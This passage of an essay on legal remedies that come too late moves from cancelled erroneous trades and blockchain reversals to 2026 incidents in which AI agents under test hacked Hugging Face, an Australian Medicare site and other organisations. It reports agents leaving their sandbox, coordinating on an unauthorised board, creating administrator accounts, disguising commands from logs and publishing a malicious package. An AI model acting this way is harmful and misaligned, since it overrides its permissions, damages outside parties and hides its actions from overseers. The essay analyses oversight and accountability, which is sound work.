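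Traders deciding that afternoon whether to start buying again had to consider this risk. The official report, quoted by TraderPlanet, found that uncertainty about cancellations can make firms less willing to trade. Many firms told investigators that they objected to the 60 percent cutoff and to a process that "was not transparent". The best argument for letting most bad trades stand is that a falling market needs buyers, and they will stay away if an exchange may later cancel their purchases under a rule it has not yet chosen.

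Regulators responded by setting more of the rules in advance. In June 2010 the New York Stock Exchange proposed replacing a section on "Unusual Circumstances" with specific rules for events involving 20 or more securities, according to the Federal Register. The exchanges also began pausing trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five minutes (Misunderstood Finance, 2010).

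### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a brokerage in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. In July 2012 it installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old program, and the old program was still on the eighth server. That program no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it would keep trading after an order had been filled.

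The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that after the market opened on August 1, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while handling just 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of others that it still had to obtain. It lost more than $460 million. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working, which switched on the old program there too.

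The NYSE canceled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved at least 30 percent from the opening. Exchanges had set that threshold for large events after the 2010 crash. According to press reports, Knight's chief executive asked the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, to let the exchanges cancel more trades, and she refused. Most of the trades were far below the threshold. The SEC counted 37 stocks that moved more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

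Someone who sold to Knight at 6 percent above the morning's price could not have known that Knight did not want the shares, and might already have spent the money on other shares. Knight was the only party that could have prevented the mistake. If exchanges cancelled trades caused by a firm's faulty software, firms would have less reason to test their software. But the SEC noted that some investors got worse prices because of Knight's orders, and the cancellation rules offered them no remedy.

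The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, the Los Angeles Times reported. Investors rescued it with $400 million, and it merged with a rival the next year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC (2013) brought under a rule requiring brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach the market.

### Price bands, and two days when they failed

Since 2013, exchanges have tried to prevent extreme trades instead of canceling them. Under a system called limit up-limit down, computers calculate a stock's average price over the previous five minutes and block trades outside a band around it. For most large companies, the band is 5 percent either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

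For years, officials could cancel trades that the price bands had allowed. Commenters had pointed out this mismatch from the start, according to MIAX Pearl (2022), another exchange. In 2022, the exchanges moved to make their cancellation rules permanent and narrower (Federal Register, 2022). During normal trading hours, officials can now review a trade mainly when the bands did not apply to it or did not work.

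On January 24, 2023, the NYSE's staff failed to shut down a backup system properly. As a result, the main system behaved as if the morning auctions that set opening prices had already taken place, and it started trading in about 250 stocks without them. No price bands limited the first trades. The NYSE canceled more than 4,000 trades, and said in a statement published by Markets Media that it had declared trades void on its own initiative.

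On June 3, 2024, a software fault disrupted the price bands. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, which had closed at about $627,000 the previous trading day, appeared to sell for $185. The NYSE canceled the cheap trades and allowed no appeal. But while trading was paused, customers of Interactive Brokers had ordered shares without setting a maximum price, hoping for a bargain. When trading resumed, some paid more than $740,000. The NYSE refused to cancel those purchases, and the broker lost about $48 million after taking over many of them. The refusal seems severe because the customers had relied on a false price that the market's systems had published, but the people who sold to them had done nothing wrong.

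### Quoine and B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed nearly all the orders that kept its market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders, so the program stopped quoting new prices for ether in bitcoin. Over six days the existing orders ran out. Quoine's system then wrongly flagged two customers as unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and began buying ether for them at any price.

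The trading firm B2C2 also used a program, written by its director, Maxime Boonen. If the program found too few orders, it used a default price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it would keep running. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine's system settled the trades at once, but the next day Quoine canceled them and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account.

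B2C2 sued, and in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades, because filled orders were "irreversible" under its terms. Quoine had posted a statement on its website claiming a right to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but it had not told users that this changed their contract.

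B2C2 did not get the coins back, however. By the time of the trial judge's decision, Bitcoin's price had risen so much that he thought returning them would cause Quoine substantial hardship, so he left B2C2 to claim damages. Quoine's reversal of the trades was unlawful, but it was itself a *fait accompli*.

Quoine's main defense was mistake. A contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. A Singapore court can also set a contract aside if the other side didn't know of the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably. Neither B2C2 nor the two customers knew about the trades until they were over, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

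The majority looked to the programmer, Boonen, because B2C2's program was deterministic. It always gave the same output for the same input, so its behavior reflected his choices. They asked whether he had written it knowing that only a mistaken trader would accept such a price, and intending to profit from the mistake. Anything he learned before the trades would also have counted, because he could have left the program running to exploit an error. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to protect his firm against unexpected events, and that he knew nothing of Quoine's fault at the time.

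Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen's own reaction was to email Quoine at 6:15 the next morning under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have allowed the reversal because the error was obvious and nobody claimed that reversing the trades would hurt an outsider, although B2C2's program had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin elsewhere.

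Mance's result is fairer, since B2C2 had done nothing to earn a price 250 times too high. But his test would leave traders unsure which unusual prices a judge might later find absurd. A stock exchange avoids this problem because its rules for cancelling trades depend on the price and the time, so officials do not need to know what anyone was thinking. Quoine could have put such a rule in its contract.

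The majority's approach also works best for programs like Boonen's. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". The programmer of such a computer may not be thinking of any particular trade.

### Reversals without an exchange

Quoine could reverse the trades because it controlled the database. On a public blockchain, many separate computers keep the same ledger. A transfer is final soon after they accept it, and no official can cancel it.

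In 2016 investors put about $150 million of ether into The DAO, a fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program paid each withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance. On June 17 an attacker used this flaw to withdraw the same money repeatedly, taking about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. But the fund's code kept the attacker from moving the ether out for several weeks. On July 20, most of Ethereum's computers switched to new software that moved The DAO's ether, including the stolen part, to an account from which investors could reclaim it.

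Nearly everyone could recover their ether, and because the thief had not been able to spend it, the change hurt few outsiders. Opponents objected that a blockchain is valuable because nobody can rewrite it. The DAO's terms also made its code the final authority, so the attacker had arguably done only what investors had agreed to allow. Some of the developers who supported the change had invested in the fund, and only a small share of ether holders voted on it. Some users kept running the old software, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the theft still stands.

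In November 2017 a fault locked up more than 500,000 ether belonging to other people. They asked for a change similar to the earlier rescue, but Ethereum's users did not adopt one.

The validators of the blockchain Sui, who run the computers that confirm its transactions, acted much faster. On May 22, 2025, an attacker exploited an arithmetic error in Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui, and took about $223 million. Within hours, the validators froze about $162 million of it by ignoring all transfers from the attacker's accounts. Validators with roughly 90 percent of the voting power then approved a software change that moved the frozen money without the attacker's signature. Cetus added its own reserves and a $30 million loan from the Sui Foundation, and reopened in June with most customers' funds restored.

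Critics replied that if about a hundred validators can freeze a thief's account, they can freeze anyone's, perhaps at a government's request, and that the owner has no judge to appeal to. The vote was public and the foundation abstained, but validators had already imposed the freeze without a vote. A slower process might have saved much less, because the attacker had already moved about $60 million to Ethereum, where Sui's validators could not freeze it.

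## AI agents that entered outside computer systems in 2026

Sui's validators knew about the Cetus theft within hours and could freeze most of the money. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, entered the computers of organizations that had nothing to do with the tests. The developers say nobody intended this. One of those organizations noticed the intrusion within days but could not tell whose agents were responsible. Another, an Australian government agency, learned of the intrusion from the developer almost three months later.

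### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI had meant to seal off the test environment, but according to its technical report of August 2026, agents reached the internet on July 8 and searched for material that might help them complete the tests. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets.

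More than 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* takes these figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, it had worked out that an autonomous AI system was responsible but did not know which model (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. On July 20 OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials (passwords and access keys) among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, so the companies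 realized they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) made this public on July 21.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. On May 26 one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed unauthorized internet access. On June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, an alert led staff to a test of the same kind, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. It shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials but resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

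The decision on June 27 had much the same effect as a judge's refusal to grant a stay, but Hugging Face could not argue against it because nobody outside OpenAI knew a decision was being made.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so they did not establish when the company first knew of the problem. METR, which took no payment, found that agents had disguised some of the commands they ran in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, so even the logs need checking. The tests also left out safeguards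 that OpenAI's products have, so they cannot show how often a customer's agent would do the same thing.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Closing the door and recovering the copies

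The agents' access was the easiest thing to reverse. Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It also checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created in its own systems and began rebuilding those systems.

The agents had also downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code, and one had copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face can delete the public copy, but not any copies that people downloaded first. As with the Scientology tapes, a court could order OpenAI to return or destroy its copies. But investigators may need the logs that contain the copied material, so a judge would probably have to order OpenAI to lock those logs away and destroy them later.

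If a developer has trained a model on copied material, the model may retain some of it even after the developer deletes the files. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. A court could in principle order a developer to delete a large AI model, at much greater cost. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack. It also moved the stored copies to restricted storage.

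### An Australian Medicare website

Early on June 19 in Australia (June 18 in the United States), an OpenAI agent entered a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had assigned it to research spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government gave Parliament in November to reconstruct what happened next.

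OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by August 12, during a review of old test and training runs. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare and Centrelink. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the site offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the intrusion on September 19, and he announced it on September 24.

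| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Agents enter | July 11 | June 19 |
| Developer connects its agents to the intrusion | July 20 (9 days later) | By August 12 (54 days) |
| Owner of the system knows of the intrusion | By July 16 (5 days) | September 11 (84 days) |
| Public learns whose agents they were | July 21 (10 days) | September 24 (97 days) |
| Legislators question OpenAI | Senator's letter, September 9 (60 days) | Hearing, October 6 (109 days) |

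OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At the hearing in Sydney on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded the company should have given notice sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the government might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

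Kwon was right to concede the point. The agent had finished long before September, but the flaw it had used was still there, and someone with worse intentions could have found it. The government was slow too. Albanese said investigators would ask why its systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI's agent read parts of the Medicare site's internal files, obtained a list of file names, created a small test file and saw unpublished statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The government could delete the test file and fix the flaw, and the minister responsible asked officials to move the data to a newer, better-protected site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Nobody could reverse the disclosure of the statistics, but they were not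 very sensitive.

The loss of trust was more serious. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did, and the agency's security chief wanted the company to publish nothing unless both agreed. That might have helped the investigation, but it would also have let the agency and OpenAI, which had the most to explain, decide when the public found out.

### Anthropic's test intrusions

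On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests the company had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The incidents dated back to April, so at least one went undisclosed for at least three months. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

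One of the models had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. PyPI can remove a package quickly, but this does not repair computers that have already run it. Each computer's owner has to discover the problem and fix it, and cannot retrieve any information that a malicious package has sent elsewhere.

### Who a court could order to stop

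A judge cannot usefully order an AI agent to do anything, because the agent has no legal personality, has no money to pay a fine and cannot be jailed. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds the parties to the lawsuit, their officers, employees and agents, and others who act together with them, once they have actual notice of it. "Agents" here means people and companies, so a judge has to direct an order about an AI agent at the company that developed or runs it, or at the user who gave it the task.

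A court order to stop works well when the company responsible is known and the conduct continues. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California barred Bidder's Edge, a price-comparison company, from using automated programs to search eBay's auctions without permission. The company knew what its programs were doing and could turn them off.

On the weekend of July 11, Hugging Face did not know whom to sue, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Courts do allow suits against unknown defendants. In 2010 Microsoft sued the unnamed operators of a network of infected computers, and a federal judge ordered the company that managed ".com" addresses to disable 277 of those addresses. Such an order helps if the attacker depends on a service whose owner will obey it. Hugging Face could end the agents' access faster by replacing its own credentials.

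By July 20 a judge could have ordered OpenAI to stop, but the company was already trying to. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down everything running on that family of models, but then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. To be sure of compliance, a judge would have to require something more than a promise to stop, such as a list of every running copy and regular sworn reports. Judge Xinis similarly required the government to tell her what it was doing to bring Abrego Garcia back.

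If a company's agent violated such an order, the company could be held in civil contempt even if nobody intended the violation. The Supreme Court held in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949) that civil contempt does not require willful disobedience. Criminal contempt requires willfulness, so it is poorly suited to cases where a developer learns of its agent's violation only afterward.

The right defendant also depends on where the model runs. OpenAI can switch off a model on its own computers, whoever is using it, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to analyze the attack because commercial AI services had blocked its requests as possible hacking. GLM-5.2's developer could not have switched off that copy, so only an order against the user would have been effective.

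Hugging Face might also sue OpenAI for the cost of its investigation and repairs. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows victims to recover such costs, but only from someone who intentionally entered a computer without permission. OpenAI's explanation that its agents acted in ways nobody intended would be a strong defense. A negligence claim would depend instead on whether the company had been careful enough, and the decision of June 27 would be important evidence. But American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss.

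### Where the inquiries stand

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on September 9. He called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behavior and asked for answers to 16 questions by October 1, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies information for assessing its models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley does not appear to have published findings by early December, and he will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

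An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC usually keeps investigations confidential, and it does not appear to have brought a case over these incidents. Unlike a Senate subcommittee, it can ask a court for an injunction or negotiate a binding settlement.

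Australia has gone further in planning new rules than in enforcing existing ones. The federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned, though it has not published the full review. One recommendation was to consider a new offense for a company whose model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in.

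The Australian government also plans to create an AI safety regulator and require companies to report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that reporting is now at their discretion and have said they would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had already advised placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Such experts might have questioned the decision to keep a test running. The government intends to introduce its bill in 2027.

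The committee's final report recommends firm deadlines for reporting incidents. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the recommendations would also stop regulators from using information in certain compulsory reports to penalize the company that made them, although regulators could still penalize it after an independent investigation. Companies would then have less reason to delay a report. But in a case like the Medicare breach, the regulator would have to gather its own evidence, much of which would be in the company's logs.

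## Whether machine delegates would routinely outrun courts and legislatures

The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare website had done so before anyone outside the company could ask a judge to stop them. Incidents like these could become routine if people, firms and governments make AI agents their delegates, giving them authority to act on their behalf, for much more of their business. The argument that courts and legislatures would then usually come too late has five premises:

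1. An agent can complete an act before anyone who might object knows of it.
2. Courts grant emergency orders only against a known and imminent harm, and only to a plaintiff whom it threatens.
3. Agents would act so often that courts could hear only a tiny share of the resulting disputes.
4. Other people, and other agents, would build on the results before a court ruled.
5. Courts would then leave the results in place to protect those who had relied on them.

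Someone who accepts only the first two claims should worry about acts that nobody can reverse, but could still expect courts to correct the rest afterward. The last three claims are needed to show that those corrections would also fail.

### Which premises already hold

Computers can already complete short actions before anyone notices. Knight Capital's faulty program, which was far simpler than today's agents, made millions of trades in 45 minutes. But if work takes months and is visible from the street, people will notice it before it is finished.

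The rules on emergency orders are the same whether a person or a program acts, but delegation can make their gaps more harmful. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) imagine a prisoner who will suffer permanent damage to his eyesight unless he takes a medicine every day for a month. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the doses. The prisoner's lawyer cannot return his call until the next day, too late for a temporary restraining order. The prisoner can still sue the warden for damages, which the state would probably pay.

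If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. The system is not a "person" under the civil rights statute, the state is immune, and the medical staff did not know the note was false. An official who kept using a system he knew to be withholding medicine could still be liable for his own indifference, but the first prisoner it harmed would find that indifference hard to prove.

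It is less clear that agents already act in numbers that courts cannot handle. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". That figure does not show how many decisions each use involves. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that lawmakers generally did not write existing laws for the tiny decisions that billions of agents could make in the future.

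Courts could cope with a million decisions that share one mistake, because a single class action can deal with all of them, as Justice Murphy's declaration did for Robodebt. Courts would have much more trouble if the decisions were wrong in many different ways, which is more likely with agents that adapt to each situation than with a fixed formula.

Others can usually build on what an agent has done only if the agent controls something valuable, such as money, property or official permission. Most public examples of such control are small. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes trials in which Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, and an improved version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The losses were small because Claude controlled only a small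 shop. Models have become much more capable since then, but capability does not give an agent authority. An agent that could transfer land, approve loans or grant visas would affect far more people, but someone would first have to decide to give it that power.

Courts protect only some of those who relied on an act. Judges have protected DACA recipients and many creditors of bankrupt companies, but they struck the indemnity Serta's lenders had bargained for and made JELD-WEN sell its factory. A company that deploys an agent whose authority it knows is in dispute deserves no more protection than Serta's lenders. Strangers who deal with the agent in good faith have a better claim, and there could be a great many of them.

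### A race between the act and the order

Let C be the time an act takes to complete. Let D be the time until someone detects it, F the further time needed to file a case, and R the time a judge then needs to rule. The act escapes prior restraint if

C < D + F + R

Advance notice makes D negative. For example, a state that sets an execution date a month ahead gives the prisoner some time to get a ruling, even though the execution itself is short.

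The result also depends on what counts as completion. In the removal flights case, the government and Judge Boasberg disagreed about whether a removal was complete once the plane had left American airspace.

Agents often perform a long series of short acts. Each act may be over before a court can intervene, but an order can still stop later ones. Suppose an agent makes one unauthorized payment of $50 every second. The victim notices after an hour, her lawyers file two hours later, and a judge orders the agent's operator to stop it an hour after that. In those four hours, the agent makes 14,400 payments worth $720,000. The table shows what it would cost to reverse as many of them as possible.

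| Share that is reversible | Reversible payments | Permanent payments | Cost of reversal at $0.10 each | Cost of reversal at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14,256 | 144 | $1,426 | $2,851,200 |
| 90% | 12,960 | 1,440 | $1,296 | $2,592,000 |
| 50% | 7,200 | 7,200 | $720 | $1,440,000 |

The ten-cent cost applies if a bank can find and cancel the payments in bulk. If 99 percent are reversible, the victims lose only $7,200, plus the small cost of reversal. The $200 cost applies if a person has to examine each payment. Nobody would normally spend $200 to recover $50, so all 14,400 payments would stand, including the 99 percent that were reversible. A small importer has the same problem when a lawsuit costs more than its tariff refund.

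The reversible share also shrinks as recipients spend the money or pass it on. If all 14,400 payments were reversible at first, but half of those still reversible became permanent each week, only three or four would be reversible after 12 weeks, which is how long Services Australia was unaware of the intrusion into its website.

Faster judges would help less than faster detection. If the victim took five days to notice, roughly as long as Hugging Face may have taken, instead of an hour, the agent would make 442,800 payments before the order. Even if lawyers and judges worked instantly, they would prevent only 10,800 of those payments, about 2.4 percent.

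The model leaves out the time it takes to carry out an order. That can be days if a company has to search for running copies of an AI model, as OpenAI did in July.

### Objections to the argument

Computers keep logs, and software can reverse many of the payments and database entries an AI agent makes, but only if developers have built the means to do so. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism, a way to undo what an agent did because of a bad record. Two widely used tests check whether an agent acted correctly, but not whether anyone could trace and undo its mistakes. The survey covers research, so it probably understates what banks and exchanges can already reverse. But an agent that works across several companies may leave changes in all of them that no single company can fully undo, and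 nobody can reverse the disclosure of a secret.

Another reply is that one order can stop every copy of a system. An order to stop 10,000 employees depends on each of them obeying, but a company can switch off 10,000 copies of a model at once. However, it cannot switch off open-weight copies on other people's computers, and *Trump v. CASA* may prevent a federal judge from ordering more than the plaintiff needs.

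An order that reaches so widely also makes a judge's mistake more harmful. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one trial judge's reading of a law could change the behavior of every agent designed to follow the law. They suggest that a panel of trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. A panel would probably produce fewer eccentric rulings, but it would take longer to assemble, which would increase R.

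Machine delegates are unlikely to outrun courts and legislatures on most construction, because building will still take time and neighbors can see it happening. These limits offer less protection against demolition, which took as little as three days at the East Wing, and against harm that requires no physical work, such as withholding medicine. Agents could also speed up the planning and paperwork that now give opponents their first notice of a project.

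Damages might deter harm even if no court could act in time. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state claims that the company endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled people about safety (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The suit came four months after the attack, but a costly defeat could still make every developer more careful.

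Deterrence is weaker when the harm consists of many small losses. In the payments example, suppose the agent's operator keeps $20 of each payment, or $288,000 in total. If one victim in ten sues and recovers $50, the operator pays $72,000 and keeps $216,000. To make the operator pay for all the harm, courts would have to award each successful claimant ten times the loss, or a class action would have to include every victim.

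O'Keefe and colleagues give further reasons not to rely on after-the-fact penalties. A sophisticated agent may hide its actions, victims may be unable to prove what caused their loss, a company may be unable to pay, and immunity often protects governments. Insurers could require safeguards as a condition of coverage, but they need data on past losses to set a price, and little exists for new kinds of agents.

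Finally, other programs could review agents as fast as the agents act. A broker's software already blocks some erroneous orders before they reach an exchange. This addresses the timing problem directly, because the review comes before the act and needs no plaintiff. But the reviewing program applies rules that someone chose beforehand, and if it fails to detect the same errors as the agent, it will approve them every time. Automated review works well for clear limits, such as a maximum payment, but much less well for questions on which judges disagree, such as whether a president may impose tariffs under an emergency statute.

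### Legislatures when technology speeds up

Legislatures have more power than courts to change the law for everyone, but they usually need years. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021, before AI agents were in wide use, and entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers have since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes an AI system's risks will stay fairly stable after its release. They also think regulators could be unable to step in promptly because monitoring is intermittent and enforcement is divided between national authorities and the EU's AI Office.

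The British government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most advanced AI. It had not done so when Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) published *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, and the government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no bill to do so.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. They expect the acceleration to be uneven, with human institutions speeding up less than research. If lawmaking did not speed up at all, a law that took as long as the AI Act, six years and eight months from proposal to first high-risk duties, would arrive after about 67 years' worth of change at the old pace. They also argue that some chances to act close early, so people cannot leave every problem for more advanced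 AI to solve later.

Nobody knows whether progress will accelerate that much, but a legislature that waits for each new kind of act to cause harm before responding will often be late even at today's pace. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself. It notes that society was once expected to reject autonomous agents unless someone could credibly make them safe, and that this prediction has not come true.

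Legislatures can move quickly when a majority agrees, as Congress did over the Wheeling bridge. They can also pass rules in advance that slow acts down, like the waiting period for large mergers. A law could provide that a large transfer of property by an AI agent becomes final only after 24 hours. That would lengthen C, which may be easier than shortening D, F and R, though it would give up some of the speed that people use agents for. The people affected would also need notice of the transfer so that they could act before the waiting period ended.

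### Identifying agents and undoing their acts

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared technical systems operating outside the agents. One is identity binding, which would verify a person or company and link it to an agent, much as a license plate links a car to its owner. An intermediary could hold the name and disclose it only when someone had a legal reason to ask. Each running copy of an agent could also carry its own ID, linking it to any helper agents it created. A victim would then spend less time finding out whom to sue.

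An agent that breaks into a system has no reason to show an ID, so IDs work best where a service refuses to deal with agents that lack one. Chan and colleagues also propose separate channels for agents, which a service could close in an emergency without interrupting service to human customers. They acknowledge that IDs could help attackers choose targets, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

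The proposed rollbacks would make a larger share of acts reversible and make each reversal easier. For example, two people could agree that a payment between their agents will be reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. The agreement would also weaken any later claim of reliance, because both sides would have known that the payment was provisional.

Rollbacks cannot repair physical injuries. Merchants may also resist them, because frequent reversals make demand hard to predict. And if reversal is easy, developers and users may take less care to prevent mistakes. To counter this, Chan and colleagues suggest insurance that makes users pay a premium and part of each loss. Unlike an ID, which is useful only if others recognize it, a rollback system can be useful even if few companies adopt it. Banks and social media companies already reverse some transactions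 and posts, but it is unclear how well rollbacks would work for agents that act across many companies.

### Agents that refuse

In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse illegal acts, at least in sensitive government work. The idea borrows from the law of agency, under which a human agent must obey the law whatever the employer orders. If this worked, the agent would stop before the act began, so nobody would need an emergency order. Governments would test agents before giving them powerful roles. O'Keefe and colleagues are less certain what to require of private companies.

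They also suggest canceling the legal effects of what lawless agents do. A person could get out of a bad contract that such an agent induced, and a court could set aside a regulatory order that came largely from one. An owner would then gain less by acting first. But cancellation could hurt people who had relied on the contract or the order, so judges would face the same choice as in the bankruptcy and DACA cases.

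Nobody yet knows how to make an agent follow any set of rules reliably. A harder problem is that many faits accomplis involve acts whose legality is disputed, such as the emergency tariffs and the White House ballroom. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict how a court would rule, but note that many rules binding the executive branch never reach a court. It is also unclear whether Congress could require an agent to disregard the president's own interpretation of a law. Refusal is more promising for clear crimes, such as breaking into a computer, than for disputes like these. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) reports that more than forty scholars discussed the research agenda at a workshop in August 2025.

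Some developers already publish rules on irreversible actions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions and says the moment just before one is generally the best time to pause for human confirmation. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, also calls for them to limit unwanted side effects. These rules are voluntary, and the intrusions of 2026 show that models do not always stay within their instructions, although some of those tests ran without the usual safeguards. A pause for confirmation also mainly protects the agent's user, and other people whom the act would harm may never learn that the agent asked.

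### Checking the law before each act

Blycha and colleagues complain that courts answer questions about agents "slowly, retrospectively". They propose a register that would tie each AI system to an identified person or company. Each system would come with machine-readable legal documents, which software would check every time the agent acted. The documents could include the statutes and court rulings then in force, and the design provides for revoking an agent's authority. A new injunction could therefore reach every registered agent as soon as someone translated it into a form the software could apply.

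That translation could take time and introduce errors. An instruction such as "take all measures at your disposal" is harder to check than "make no payment above $10,000." The paper lists participants outside the framework as a limit and empirical validation as an open question. Until most services refuse unregistered agents, the system would mainly restrain people who had chosen to join it.

### Reviewing agencies that use AI

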